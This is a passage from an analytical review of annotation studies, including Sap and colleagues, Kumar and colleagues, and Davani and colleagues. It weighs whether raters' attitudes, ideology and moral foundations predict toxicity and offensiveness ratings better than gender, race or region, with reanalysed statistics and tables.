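The racist beliefs scale is the best predictor, but its items closely resemble the posts being rated. The items include claims that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States and that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. The five posts include one claiming that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal because Italians were once treated similarly, and another remarking that being white brings no government benefits. Raters who agree with the items probably agree with the posts, and few people call their own opinions racist. In that case, the correlation would show little more than that raters are consistent. The correlation is also stronger for racism ratings (-0.574) than for offensiveness ratings (-0.513), as one would expect if the overlap between items and posts contributes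 to it.

The order of the questions may have made this worse. Raters answered the attitude scales right after the 15 posts, when they had just judged which ones were racist. In *Hate Speech and Constitutional Protection*, the source of the two speech scales, Cowan, Resendez and colleagues (2002) studied how reminding people of the harm of hate speech, or of the importance of free speech, affects related attitudes and values. Reading five racist posts might well act as such a reminder.

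Attitudes still predict offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts better than gender and race do when every scale that mentions race or offensive speech is excluded. Of the remaining scales, altruism does best, explaining 14.4% of the variance, about four times as much as gender and race together. Its items on social justice and equal opportunity are arguably still close to the subject of race. The empathy scale is further from it, since its items cover trying to imagine how one would feel in somebody else's place and becoming sad when others cry. Empathy explains 8.1%, more than twice as much as gender and race together, while traditionalism explains 4.2%, only slightly more than they do. The advantage of attitudes therefore falls from roughly seven times the demographic figure to about four, or to about two if altruism is also excluded. For the vulgar posts, traditionalism is the best predictor,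 although none of its items mention swearing, and gender and race have no significant association with the ratings.

A second reply is based on the posts in African American English. Those posts make no claims about discrimination, so a rater's wish to be consistent cannot explain why people who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale found them more racist. The scale must therefore measure something besides agreement with the five anti-Black posts. But the correlation is only 0.089, so this argument can defend only a small part of the 26%.

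The free speech scale may partly measure prejudice. In eight studies with 1,624 people, White and Crandall (*Freedom of Racist Speech*, 2017) found that more prejudiced participants were more likely to defend racist songs or social media comments as free speech (r = 0.43). Prejudice did not predict this defence when identical speech was directed at co-workers, so the participants were not applying a general principle.

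The ratings that Sap and colleagues collected fit this account fairly well. In the second study, supporters of offensive speech tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, though the association just missed significance. They rated posts in African American English as more racist (0.217). In the first study, raters' views on free speech had no significant association with how offensive they found swearing. A consistent believer in free speech might be expected to tolerate all three kinds of post, so a developer who used this scale to identify civil libertarians would probably pick up many people who are lenient only about racism.

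### Race as a predictor in other datasets

Other researchers have found clearer effects of race. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three groups of young American adults: one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control group as neither. All three rated the same online comments, many of which mentioned these communities. The raters' identity was a statistically significant factor in their ratings of comments about identity. The recruiting company had admitted only people who scored at least 75% on a screening test that came with explanations of their wrong answers. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two communities, but it would still have made the groups' standards more alike, so the differences may be larger among untrained raters. Goyal and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so they could not test whether attitudes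 would have predicted the ratings better.

The direction of the difference varies between datasets. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black raters found anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), where members and non-members of various communities rated content aimed at those communities, outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content about Asians. *ModelCitizens* suggests that Americans outside the first three groups have become sensitive on those groups' behalf and overestimate the harm. Opposite effects like these within a single dataset can cancel out in the average gap between groups.

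Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, designed a measure that works post by post, so opposite effects on two posts do not cancel out. They look for posts whose ratings form two separate peaks, then test whether sorting the raters by a trait such as race reduces the split more than sorting them at random into groups of the same sizes. They applied the measure to four datasets and linked raters' ethnicity to the splits in all except the one from *Annotators with Attitudes*.

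The exception may reflect the limits of the data more than the influence of race. The dataset has only five or six ratings per post, whereas Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliable results can take up to 20. For some posts, no grouping of the raters would have removed the split. The small coefficients for race in the second study are therefore weak grounds for dropping race from a model, especially one meant for posts about particular communities.

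### Empathy and the difference between women and men

In the first study, women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did, but their lower scores on racist beliefs account for only about two fifths of that gap. Empathy, altruism and each of the speech scales, taken one at a time, account for between a third and a half. No single attitude explains the gender gap as racist beliefs appear to explain the racial one, although several in combination might.

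Cowan and Khatchadourian (2003) studied why women and men differ in their attitudes to hate speech and free speech. They examined three possible mediators: empathy, interdependence (how far people define themselves through their relationships) and "ways of knowing" (roughly, whether someone enters into an opposing argument or stands back to criticise it). According to Sap and colleagues, this work linked greater empathy to being more able and willing to recognise and label hate speech, and found that women see more harm in hate speech and men place more value on free speech.

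Among the 641 raters, women scored higher on empathy (correlation 0.260) and lower on support for offensive speech (-0.198). In an experiment with 457 people, many of them recruited through a German news magazine's Facebook page, Claudia Wilhelm and Sven Joeckel also found women more concerned than men about fairness and about avoiding harm to others. *Hate speech from women is judged harsher than that from men* (2018), a summary of their study, reports that participants judged hateful comments more severely when the writer was a woman. The effect of a rater's gender may therefore depend on who the rater imagines wrote the post.

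Downs (2006) tested authoritarianism, liberalism and individualism as further predictors of attitudes to speech among 99 women and 56 men at an American university. Students are a narrow group, and answering an opinion survey is different from labelling posts. Still, this research gives developers reason to expect that "gender" in a model of toxicity ratings stands in for several traits that a questionnaire could measure directly.

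### Sexist attitudes and misogynistic tweets

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) tested whether sexist beliefs predict ratings of sexist posts, as beliefs about race may predict ratings of racist ones. The study involved 109 American crowd workers and 140 tweets directed at seven public figures who had agreed to take part. The team, which included an expert in anti-discrimination and media law, had judged 50 of the tweets to be hate speech. In the first phase, each worker labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not. In the second, each worker sorted another 15 into five kinds of hate speech, each with a description and examples, or into "not hate speech".

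Workers then completed three questionnaires. One measured the Big Five personality traits. Another measured the two parts of moral identity: moral self (how closely people identify with moral values) and moral integrity (how much they want their actions to match their principles). The third, the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, separately measured hostile sexism and benevolent sexism (the belief that women have special virtues and need protection).

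Over both phases, hostile sexism had almost no relation to the share of tweets a worker tagged as hate speech (a rank correlation of 0.132, too weak to distinguish from zero with 109 people). Benevolent sexism was a much stronger predictor. Workers who scored higher on it tagged a larger share of tweets as hate speech (0.477) and agreed less often with the experts (-0.467). A protective attitude toward women would explain this if it led people to see hatred in tweets that were merely rude.

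Other traits unrelated to women predicted tagging about as well. Moral integrity had the highest correlation (0.567), while agreeable and conscientious workers tagged fewer tweets (-0.435 and -0.428). Left-leaning workers tagged fewer tweets than right-leaning ones and agreed with the experts more often.

Gender predicted tagging in the first phase, when women tagged 42.4% of tweets and men 31.4%. This difference converts to an r of about 0.27, which is larger than the value for hostile sexism in the same phase (0.117) and a little smaller than the value for benevolent sexism (0.337). The gap between women and men was no longer significant in the second phase, and gender had no significant effect on agreement with the experts in either phase. Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite a German study in which 40 men and 40 women judged statements about women consistently, particularly the most extreme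 ones.

Careless answering could explain some of these results. A worker who clicked at random would tag about half the tweets in the first phase and five sixths of them in the second, where five of the six options were kinds of hate speech. This worker would agree poorly with the experts and would also score near the middle of every questionnaire. Those scores would look like low conscientiousness and, if most attentive people reject sexist statements, above-average sexism. The team removed nine people who failed attention checks, but two checks will not catch every careless worker.

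The change between phases fits this explanation. Clearer instructions should leave less room for personal beliefs, but the correlation of benevolent sexism with tagging rose from 0.337 to 0.496, and that of conscientiousness strengthened from -0.220 to -0.484. The result for moral integrity is also suspicious. Moral integrity correlated at -0.607 with agreement with the experts, while moral self, from the same questionnaire, correlated at +0.384. The team argues that workers with strong principles find it hard to suppress their own values and follow instructions. Careless answers, or an error in scoring reversed items, could also produce these opposite signs.

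Interviews with nine other workers suggest why beliefs might not show up more clearly in the ratings. All nine worked mainly for the money, and most put the instructions ahead of their own opinions because a client can refuse to pay for work that breaks the rules. One woman said the rules did not always match her own idea of hate speech, "but uh, you follow the rules". She was not consistent about this, though. She wanted to allow some leeway for posts that offend by accident, and said that standing by her values sometimes got her into trouble. Another worker admitted that a borderline case could depend on the day's mood, which a questionnaire about lasting attitudes would not predict.

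Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, 2024) went further by putting gender and attitudes in the same model. They paid 43 crowd workers in Britain to relabel 1,600 posts from two datasets on sexism and misogyny. The workers answered short questionnaires on authoritarianism, on social dominance orientation (approval of hierarchies between groups) and on hostile neosexism, which includes denying that women still face discrimination and resenting feminist gains.

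Compared with moderate scorers, workers high in neosexism had about a fifth of the odds of calling a post sexist, and those high in social dominance had slightly less than a fifth. Racist beliefs were similarly associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts. This suggests that the weak result for hostile sexism in the American study may not generalize. Workers high in authoritarianism had about 14 times the odds of moderate scorers. Jiang and colleagues connect this with benevolent sexism, which other research has linked to authoritarian attitudes. Benevolent sexism was also associated with more tagging among the American workers.

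They conclude that attitudes influenced the labels, whereas the effect of gender was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. At equal attitude scores, men had about three times the odds of calling a post sexist, with a p-value of 0.032 before correction and 0.073 after it. The three attitude effects had corrected p-values of 0.039. The standard errors are too large for this difference to establish that neosexism matters more than gender.

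Agreement among the workers was also close to chance (0.02, where 1 is perfect), so the coefficients may reflect a general readiness to label posts "sexist" more than reactions to particular posts. The sample of 43 people is very small for a model with eight coefficients. Workers with very high authoritarianism scores did not differ significantly from moderate scorers, so the fourteenfold effect one step down the scale is hard to explain unless a few unusual raters produced it.

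## Political ideology as a predictor, and whether it counts as a demographic

Researchers usually measure political ideology with one question. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, the seven attitude scales took 27 questions, yet the single question about politics helped predict scores on most of the scales. More conservative raters scored higher on racist beliefs (r = 0.703), traditionalism (0.531) and support for the freedom of offensive speech (0.491). They scored lower on belief in the harm of hate speech (-0.570) and on altruism (-0.515). Squaring these correlations shows that ideology accounts for between 24% and 49% of the variance in each of these five scales, but only 7% for language purism and less than 2% for empathy.

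### Where two conservatives differ

Two conservatives can get the same score on a question about politics but hold different values. One might think that people should be free to say offensive things, and care little for custom, while another might put obedience and respect for elders first, and want platforms to remove foul language.

Among the 641 raters, support for offensive speech and traditionalism correlated at only 0.161, although both correlate with conservatism. Among raters with the same politics, the correlation would be slightly negative, at about -0.14 (a new calculation from the published correlations), so of two equally conservative raters, the more traditional one would be slightly less likely to support offensive speech.

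For posts that contain swearwords, traditionalism predicted offensiveness ratings, but views on free speech did not. Politics alone explains 2.9% of the variance in those ratings, and adding traditionalism raises this to 6.5%. Adding politics when traditionalism is already included raises the explained variance by only 0.2 percentage points. On this topic, ideology seems to predict ratings mainly because conservatives tend to be traditionalists, so a developer would do better to ask raters about tradition directly.

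### Ratings of posts about the 2024 election

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, examined ideology on a topic where we would expect it to matter. They had 34 American Mechanical Turk workers label 1,000 X posts mentioning the 2024 election, with three workers per post. Workers decided separately whether each of five labels applied: Conspiracy, Sensationalism, Speculation, Hate Speech and Satire. Speculation meant circulating unverified claims for political advantage.

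To measure how strongly a worker's group was associated with each label, the team used Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(k-1)}}$$

The chi-squared statistic, χ², measures how far the counts in each group differ from the counts expected if every group applied the label at the same rate. N is the number of judgments, here about 3,000, and k is the smaller of the number of groups and the number of possible answers. V runs from 0 (no association) to 1. For a yes-or-no label, k is 2 and V² is the share of variance in the label that the groups explain, so we can compare it with a squared correlation.

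| Rater characteristic | Label | Cramér's V | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Speculation | 0.27 | 7.3% |
| Party affiliation | Speculation | 0.17 | 2.9% |
| Ideology | Hate Speech | 0.17 | 2.9% |
| Party affiliation | Conspiracy | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Ideology | Conspiracy | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| Area of residence | All five | about 0.08 to 0.15 | 0.6% to 2.3% |
| Education | Speculation, Hate Speech, Sensationalism | about 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.5% to 1.7% |

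The percentages are new calculations. The value for ideology and Hate Speech may be slightly too low, because the paper's chi-squared statistic (111.99) implies a V of about 0.19 with 3,000 judgments.

Ideology cannot be fully compared with gender, age and race, because Wang and colleagues do not report their workers' race and their written results give no values for gender or age. They call the link between ideology and Speculation the strongest group difference they observed, so gender and age both fell below 0.27 for every label. Either could still have matched ideology on Hate Speech.

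The small number of workers is a more serious problem. The chi-squared test treats the 3,000 judgments as independent, but they come from 34 people, of whom three were Republicans and one was very conservative. Suppose that stable personal habits account for 30% of the variance in the Speculation label, because some workers apply it often and others hardly ever. Randomly sorting the 33 workers who gave their ideology into five groups would then produce an average V of about 0.18, and roughly one sorting in ten would reach 0.27. With two groups, as for men and women, the average would be about 0.08. Ideology therefore tends to get a higher V than gender simply because it has more categories.

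Centrists applied the Speculation label most, and the rank correlation between conservatism and using it was only about -0.07, which squares to 0.5%. A straight line from liberal to conservative would therefore miss most of the 7.3%. The trend was clearer for Hate Speech, which workers further to the right applied more often (0.14). In the studies by Sap and colleagues, by contrast, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist. The definition of hate speech for the election posts included false statements that damage a person's reputation, so a smear against a candidate could qualify. A rater's ideology may be of little use for predicting their judgments unless we also know whom a post attacks.

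### Politics, religion and harassment in a larger survey

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) had far more raters. In this survey, 17,280 Americans on Mechanical Turk each rated 20 comments from a pool of 107,620 taken from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The team chose more comments from the ranges of Perspective scores where a pilot had found the most disagreement. Participants answered questions about technology and toxic content before rating, and afterwards gave their demographics and said whether they had witnessed toxic content online or been its target.

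Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as flagged if the participant rated it at least "moderately toxic", and modelled how many comments each participant flagged. The table shows how the odds of flagging a random comment changed with each characteristic when the others were held constant. The last column, calculated for this report, converts each odds ratio into a probability, assuming the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

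| Rater characteristic | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Chance of flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.840 | 44.1% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.644 | 41.3% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.483 | 38.9% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.238 | 34.7% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.126 | 32.5% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.024 (not significant) | 30.5% |
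| Woman | Man | 0.952 (not significant) | 29.0% |
| Independent | Liberal | 0.901 | 27.9% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.780 | 25.1% |

An odds ratio doesn't account for group size. Combining the ratios with the group sizes gives a rough share of the variation on the model's underlying scale: about 2% for the importance of religion, 1% for having been a target, a third of 1% for age, and less than 0.1% each for politics, race and gender. Maurer and colleagues point out that this regression has no random intercepts for raters or comments, but it treats each rater's judgments as a single count and allows for extra variation between raters, so it avoids the worst of the problem they found in the POPQUORN analysis.

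Kumar and colleagues suggest that participants who had been targets of abuse may flag more comments because they empathise with other targets, while those who have only witnessed abuse may have become used to it. But the team notes that rating the comments first could have influenced participants' answers about their own experience. Someone who has just called ten comments toxic may be more likely to remember an insult as harassment.

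Politics may still affect toxicity ratings despite the near-zero result for conservatives. The model estimates one average effect over a mixture of comments, so conservatives' stricter ratings of swearing and more lenient ratings of racist posts could cancel out. The model also holds religion and parenthood constant, and these may account for some of the difference between conservatives and liberals.

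In the same paper, the team also looked for the Perspective score above which a filter should hide comments, first for everyone and then separately for each group. Accuracy was 37% with one threshold for everyone and stayed there with separate thresholds by politics. It rose to 44% with thresholds by age, 41% by religion and 40% by gender, and fell to 36% by race. This test has a similar limitation, because moving a threshold can make a filter stricter or more lenient for conservatives but cannot make it stricter about swearing and more lenient about racism. These accuracies are all below 50% because the team chose thresholds to balance missed comments against false alarms, not to maximise accuracy. Personal thresholds reached 68%, though the team appears to have fitted and scored each one on the same 20 or so ratings.

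### The same variable on different sides

Kumar and colleagues discuss politics and religion under "demographics", although their survey question on politics offers "liberal", "independent" and "conservative" as answers, and they call the variable "political attitude" in one table and "political affiliation" in another. The importance of religion to the rater has the largest odds ratio in their model, so whether the strongest predictor is a demographic or a value depends on how that variable is classified. Calling it a value is closer to how Schwartz uses the word. Without it, the largest demographic effect (an odds ratio of 1.644, for LGBTQ+ raters) is about the same size as the largest effect of an opinion, which concerns who is most responsible for dealing with toxic content. Raters who chose the sender had 0.619 times the odds of those who chose bystanders, or a ratio of 1.62 in the other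 direction.

Sap and colleagues treat political leaning as both a belief and a demographic. In the abstract, they mention it alongside racist beliefs and free speech when describing the research on beliefs that they draw on, but in the body of the paper they group it with race and gender as a demographic identity. Xu and Jurgens list political orientation with gender, race and age under "group identities" and put moral values under "individual identities". A few lines later, they refer to "political or racial attitudes".

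Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, count ideology and the importance of religion as socio-demographic. They trained models to predict individual raters' labels in Kumar and colleagues' data and in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, another set of social media comments. Their best model with rater information had an F1 score (which balances missed and false detections, with 1 as perfect) of 0.725 on hate speech, compared with 0.608 for a model that learned each rater's habits without that information. They conclude that socio-demographic attributes improve prediction. But they did not test a model without ideology and religion, so some of the gain may come from beliefs. The size of the gain also depends on the software that encodes the text. With two other encoders, a model given only the text scored about 0.70 on hate speech,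 and the best model with rater information scored 0.71.

Zhang and Çöltekin also examined which attributes mattered most by checking whether raters with similar representations in the model shared an attribute more often than chance. In the hate speech data, such raters shared an ideology 2.57 times as often as chance, a gender 1.65 times and a race 1.21 times. Even if ideology counts as an attitude, its higher ratio doesn't show that attitudes matter more than demographics, because the ratios have different maximums. Two random raters share a gender about half the time, so that ratio cannot exceed 2, while the ratio for ideology could reach about 6. The increase over chance is 65% of the possible maximum for gender, 45% for race and 30% for ideology. The model also builds its representations from these same attributes, so some clustering would appear even if an attribute had nothing to do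 with the labels.

Counting political ideology as a demographic can reverse the result of a comparison between attitudes and demographics. For the anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' first study, altruism explains 14.4% of the variance in offensiveness ratings. Gender and race explain only 3.5%, but adding politics to them raises the figure to 17.5%. Altruism, empathy and traditionalism together explain about 19%, barely more than the demographics with politics included. Only the racist beliefs scale explains much more than the demographics whether or not they include politics. Whether ideology counts as a demographic also matters for OpinionQA, a collection of American survey answers in which the predictive power of demographics comes from party affiliation.

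### Group membership or opinion?

There are good practical reasons to treat ideology as a demographic. Many people identify as liberals or conservatives much as they identify with other groups, and they can report their ideology in one answer. Recruiters can select raters by ideology, as Sap and colleagues did, and opinion polls show how common each position is in the population. So a developer can balance a panel on ideology far more easily than on belief in the harm of hate speech. This argument is strongest for party affiliation, because it names an organisation or camp.

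The case for calling political ideology an attitude is that people place themselves on the scale by considering what they think, and can move along it when they change their minds. In Sap and colleagues' data, politics correlates with all seven attitude scales but not significantly with gender or race, although recruiting by race and politics may have affected the link with race. Calling ideology a demographic can also mislead readers, because "demographics predict toxicity ratings" suggests that a panel matched to the census on age, gender and race would capture the disagreement. That does not follow if ideology accounts for most of the prediction.

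When comparing beliefs with background, ideology fits better with beliefs, but it is a much broader measure than a view on offensive speech. Its effect may also depend on background, as in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where ideology interacts with age. Researchers can avoid classifying it as either by entering ideology as a separate step, after gender and race but before the attitude scales.

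## Moral foundations and judgments of offensiveness

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire does not mention offensive speech, race or political parties, so it overlaps with the rating task much less than the racist beliefs scale or the harm scale does. It is therefore a cleaner test of whether raters' values predict their judgments.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, gave the newer version, MFQ-2, to 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. These include Latin America, Oceania, "Arab Culture" (Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Each participant first rated 40 social media comments on a five-point scale from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. They then answered the 36 questionnaire items, which gave them a score from 1 to 5 on each of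 six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

The team drew 4,554 comments from two public toxicity datasets. They chose half the comments because earlier raters tended to disagree about them, and another 40% because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. The remaining tenth expressed various moral sentiments. At least three people in every region scored each comment. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own understanding.

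All participants worked in English and reported high proficiency. Much labelling work is done this way, but people in Egypt or Vietnam who read English easily are not typical of their countries. Differences between countries might be larger, or of a different kind, among people rating comments in their own language.

### Regions and countries

Participants in Arab Culture gave the highest average score (1.19), followed by those in Latin America (1.13). The Sinosphere and Oceania both averaged 0.80. (Averages below 1 imply that the scale ran from 0 to 4.) Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences persisted when Davani and colleagues controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status, and they were only slightly smaller among participants who had received the definition.

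Scores varied more between countries than between regions. Participants in China averaged below 0.6, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. In the study's mixed-effects model, country accounted for 2.9% of the variance in scores and region for only 0.7%. Since each region contains two to four countries, the regional averages would differ somewhat even if countries in the same region were no more alike than countries in different regions.

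Excluding a single country can also change the conclusions. The team compared the scores with an index of each country's cultural similarity to the United States. Across all 21 countries, the association was not significant (p = 0.18). Without China, participants in countries more like the United States gave significantly lower scores (p = 0.005). The Chinese participants may be unusual for reasons other than culture, since two thirds were between 30 and 50, a larger share than in any other country.

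Stable differences between individuals account for 39.5% of the variance, more than ten times as much as country and region together. Davani and colleagues tried to explain some of these individual differences using moral foundations.

### How much care and purity account for

The team tested in three steps whether moral foundations mediate the regional differences. They had already shown that region predicts offensiveness scores. Next they checked whether region predicts scores on each of the six foundations, and found that it does for all six. Finally they put region and one foundation at a time into the same model, and estimated the indirect effect, which is the part of the regional difference that runs through that foundation. In a simple linear model, this is a product:

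$$\text{indirect effect} = (\text{regional difference in the foundation}) \times (\text{change in ratings per point of the foundation})$$

The indirect effect was significant for care and purity but not for equality, proportionality, loyalty or authority.

The team then separated two ways in which care might matter. A person can have a high care score because they live in a country where most people do, or because they score higher than their compatriots. Each care score is therefore the sum of a country average and a personal deviation from it:

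$$\text{care}_i = \text{care}_{\text{country}} + (\text{care}_i - \text{care}_{\text{country}})$$

The table gives the main estimates. The last two rows show how much higher a person's offensiveness scores were for each additional point on the foundation.

| Estimate | Care | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect of region | -0.034 (p < 0.001) | -0.007 (p = 0.004) |
| Indirect effect without China | -0.043 (p < 0.001) | -0.015 (p < 0.001) |
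| Personal deviation from the country average | 0.14 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Country average | 0.27 (p = 0.087) | 0.05 (p = 0.530) |

Care and purity account for only a small part of the regional differences. The highest and lowest regional averages differ by 0.39 points. An indirect effect of 0.034 would be about 9% of that gap, and one of 0.007 about 2%. These percentages are rough because the team reports a single indirect effect for eight regions without naming the two being compared, and the share would be larger for two regions with closer averages. The slope of 0.14 for care supports a similar conclusion, since care could produce a gap of 0.39 on its own only if two regions differed by 2.8 points on a scale that spans only four.

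Davani and colleagues conclude that a person's moral concerns affect their ratings more than their country's do. They base this on the p-values, which are very small for personal deviations and above 0.05 for country averages. However, the coefficient for care is almost twice as large at the country level, and for purity it is the same at both levels. The p-values differ because the study has thousands of people but only 21 countries. The 95% confidence interval for the country coefficient of care runs from about -0.04 to 0.58, so the data are consistent both with national norms having no effect and with their having four times the individual effect. A better argument for their conclusion is that people probably differ in care much more than country averages do, in which case individual differences would explain more of the variance even with a smaller coefficient.

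The abstract goes further and claims that moral values play a far more important role than geography in how people perceive offensiveness. The published figures do not support this. The 39.5% covers everything stable about a person, including general strictness and a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, and moral values are only one possible part of it. To estimate care's share, we can square the product of its slope and its standard deviation, then divide by the total variance. The standard deviations reported for four of the regions imply a total variance of about 1.8. If care scores had a standard deviation of a full point within each country, which is generous for a five-point scale, care would explain

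$$\frac{(0.14 \times 1)^2}{1.8} \approx 1.1\%$$

of the variance. That is about as much as region and less than half as much as country. Purity would add at most another 0.1%.

Care accounts for roughly 3% of the stable differences between people in the same country. Sap and colleagues found that gender explained about as much of the differences in ratings of anti-Black posts, while racist beliefs explained 26%. We would expect racist beliefs, the more specific attitude, to predict better than care, but the gap is strikingly large.

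This calculation wrongly assumes the same slope in every region. Scores rose most steeply with care in Arab Culture and fell slightly in the Sinosphere, so allowing each region its own slope would raise the share that care explains. Care might also matter a great deal for some kinds of comment and not at all for others, as traditionalism did for swearing, and an average over 4,554 mixed comments would hide this. Both possibilities are reasons not to use a single care score to adjust ratings worldwide, since it could move predictions for Chinese raters in the wrong direction.

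The team also compared participants' ratings with those of Google's Perspective classifier. Agreement rose by 0.027 for each extra point in a participant's care score, a small effect that amounts to about 0.11 over the whole range of care scores. Agreement had no significant relation to purity. Perspective tends to give these comments fairly high toxicity scores, and people who care more about harm tend to rate comments as more offensive, so part of the agreement may arise only because both give high ratings.

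These results compare moral foundations with geography. A 2026 reanalysis of the same data examines the separate question of whether moral foundations predict ratings better than age and gender do.

### Six moral clusters in D3CODE

*D3CODE* (2024) presents the data from these participants as a resource for other researchers. It also groups participants by their moral scores using K-means clustering.

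K-means treats each person's six scores as a point in six-dimensional space. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm starts with one centre for each. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. To choose the number of clusters, the researcher can use the elbow method, trying several numbers and stopping where adding another cluster no longer makes the groups much tighter. *D3CODE* has six clusters.

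The clusters are spread unevenly across regions, as expected, since region predicts all six foundation scores. Higher agreement within a cluster could therefore partly reflect a shared region. Separating the effects of cluster and region would require comparing people from the same region who are in different clusters, and people in the same cluster who live in different regions.

The six clusters also may not represent six distinct kinds of people, because k-means divides any set of points into as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the points form one continuous cloud. Two people on either side of a boundary could have almost identical scores. If people who score high on one foundation tend to score high on the others, the clusters may largely reflect levels of general moral concern. Moral clusters could serve as preference types only if people in the same cluster also judged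 comments similarly.

The variance figures from Davani and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much more alike those judgments would be. Disagreement between two people who score the same comment can be measured as the squared difference between their scores. Choosing both people from the same country, rather than from anywhere, would reduce the expected disagreement by 4% to 8%, depending on how much of the remaining variance comes from the comments. Choosing two compatriots with identical care scores would reduce it by a further 1% to 3%. The reduction from care would be smaller within a cluster, because its members have similar scores rather than identical ones, although the other foundations might reduce disagreement further.

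These estimates are for ratings in general, and agreement could rise more on particular comments. But most of the disagreement would remain within any of these groups, because the individual differences that neither country nor care explains are so large. Someone who chose one panel member from each moral cluster could not assume that each member represented the rest of the cluster.

### Comments about "cancelled" celebrities

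A much smaller study compares moral profiles directly with gender. For *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) collected YouTube comments about six celebrities who had faced calls for a boycott: J.K. Rowling, Kanye West, Lizzo, Halle Bailey, Ellen DeGeneres and Andrew Tate. Their dataset, CADE, contains 2,094 comments and 11,935 judgments from 57 volunteers: 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. Most were Italian, and all but three belonged to the two youngest of the four generations recorded.

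For each celebrity, the volunteers read a summary of the controversy and watched a short news video. They then marked whether each comment attacked the celebrity, defended them or was neutral, and rated how acceptable it was from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). They agreed moderately on whether a comment was an attack, a defense or neutral (0.501, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and much less on how acceptable it was (0.222).

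The volunteers also answered the older, 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Lo and colleagues grouped the volunteers with a method that starts with each person in a separate group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Two clusters, of 41 and 16 people, scored best on three standard measures of how well the groups are separated. The smaller cluster put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, which researchers call the binding foundations because they concern duties to one's group.

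#### Are moral profiles independent of demographics?

Lo and colleagues found no significant correlation between the foundation scores and gender, age or type of volunteer. They describe morality as an independent axis for explaining disagreement. "Independent" could mean that moral profiles are unrelated to demographics, or that they improve predictions that already account for demographics.

Testing the first claim would require a larger sample. With 57 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, and a study would miss a true correlation of 0.20 about two times in three. A study the size of CADE would have only an even chance of detecting a link as strong as the one between gender and empathy in Sap and colleagues' first study. Age was almost impossible to test because only three volunteers were older than Generation Y.

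The make-up of the clusters is also consistent with sizeable links between moral profile and both gender and activism. The smaller cluster includes 32% of the women and 20% of the men. The 95% confidence interval for that 12-point difference runs from about 11 points higher among men to 36 points higher among women. Only two of the 17 activists belong to the smaller cluster, compared with 14 of the other 40 volunteers. That difference is not quite significant, but it is hardly evidence that moral profile and activism are unrelated.

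The scoring may also be flawed. Lo and colleagues describe the agreement half of the questionnaire as running from 0 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement, the reverse of the usual direction. This may be a mistake in the description. But if the scale did run that way, and the team did not reverse the answers before combining the two halves, the foundation scores would be very noisy and would correlate poorly with everything.

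#### Do moral profiles predict the judgments better than gender?

Averaged over all the comments, the mean acceptability rating is 2.03 in both moral-profile clusters, while it is 1.96 for men and 2.07 for women. But the two clusters differ in opposite directions for different celebrities, so the gaps cancel out. The table gives the gaps for each celebrity, calculated from the published averages. A positive number in the middle column means that the smaller, group-minded cluster found the comments less acceptable than the larger cluster did.

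| Comments about | Smaller cluster minus larger cluster | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Rowling | -0.06 | 0.10 |
| West | -0.05 | 0.12 |
| Lizzo | -0.13 | 0.08 |
| Bailey | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| DeGeneres | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Tate | -0.12 | -0.04 |

The average acceptability ratings in Lo and colleagues' study do not support their conclusion that, for specific celebrities, morality appears to drive disagreement more than gender or type of volunteer does. The moral gap is larger than the gender gap for Lizzo, DeGeneres and Tate, but smaller for the other three celebrities, and both gaps average 0.12 points in absolute size. The gap between activists and researchers is larger than the moral gap for four of the six celebrities, although there were only ten researchers.

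The evidence for moral profiles is somewhat stronger on the other question, whether a comment is an attack. The smaller cluster saw attacks in 21% of the comments about Rowling and 27% of those about West, compared with 13% and 20% for the larger cluster. Men and women differed by only three percentage points in each case. Moral outlook may therefore affect how people interpret a comment more than how severely they judge it.

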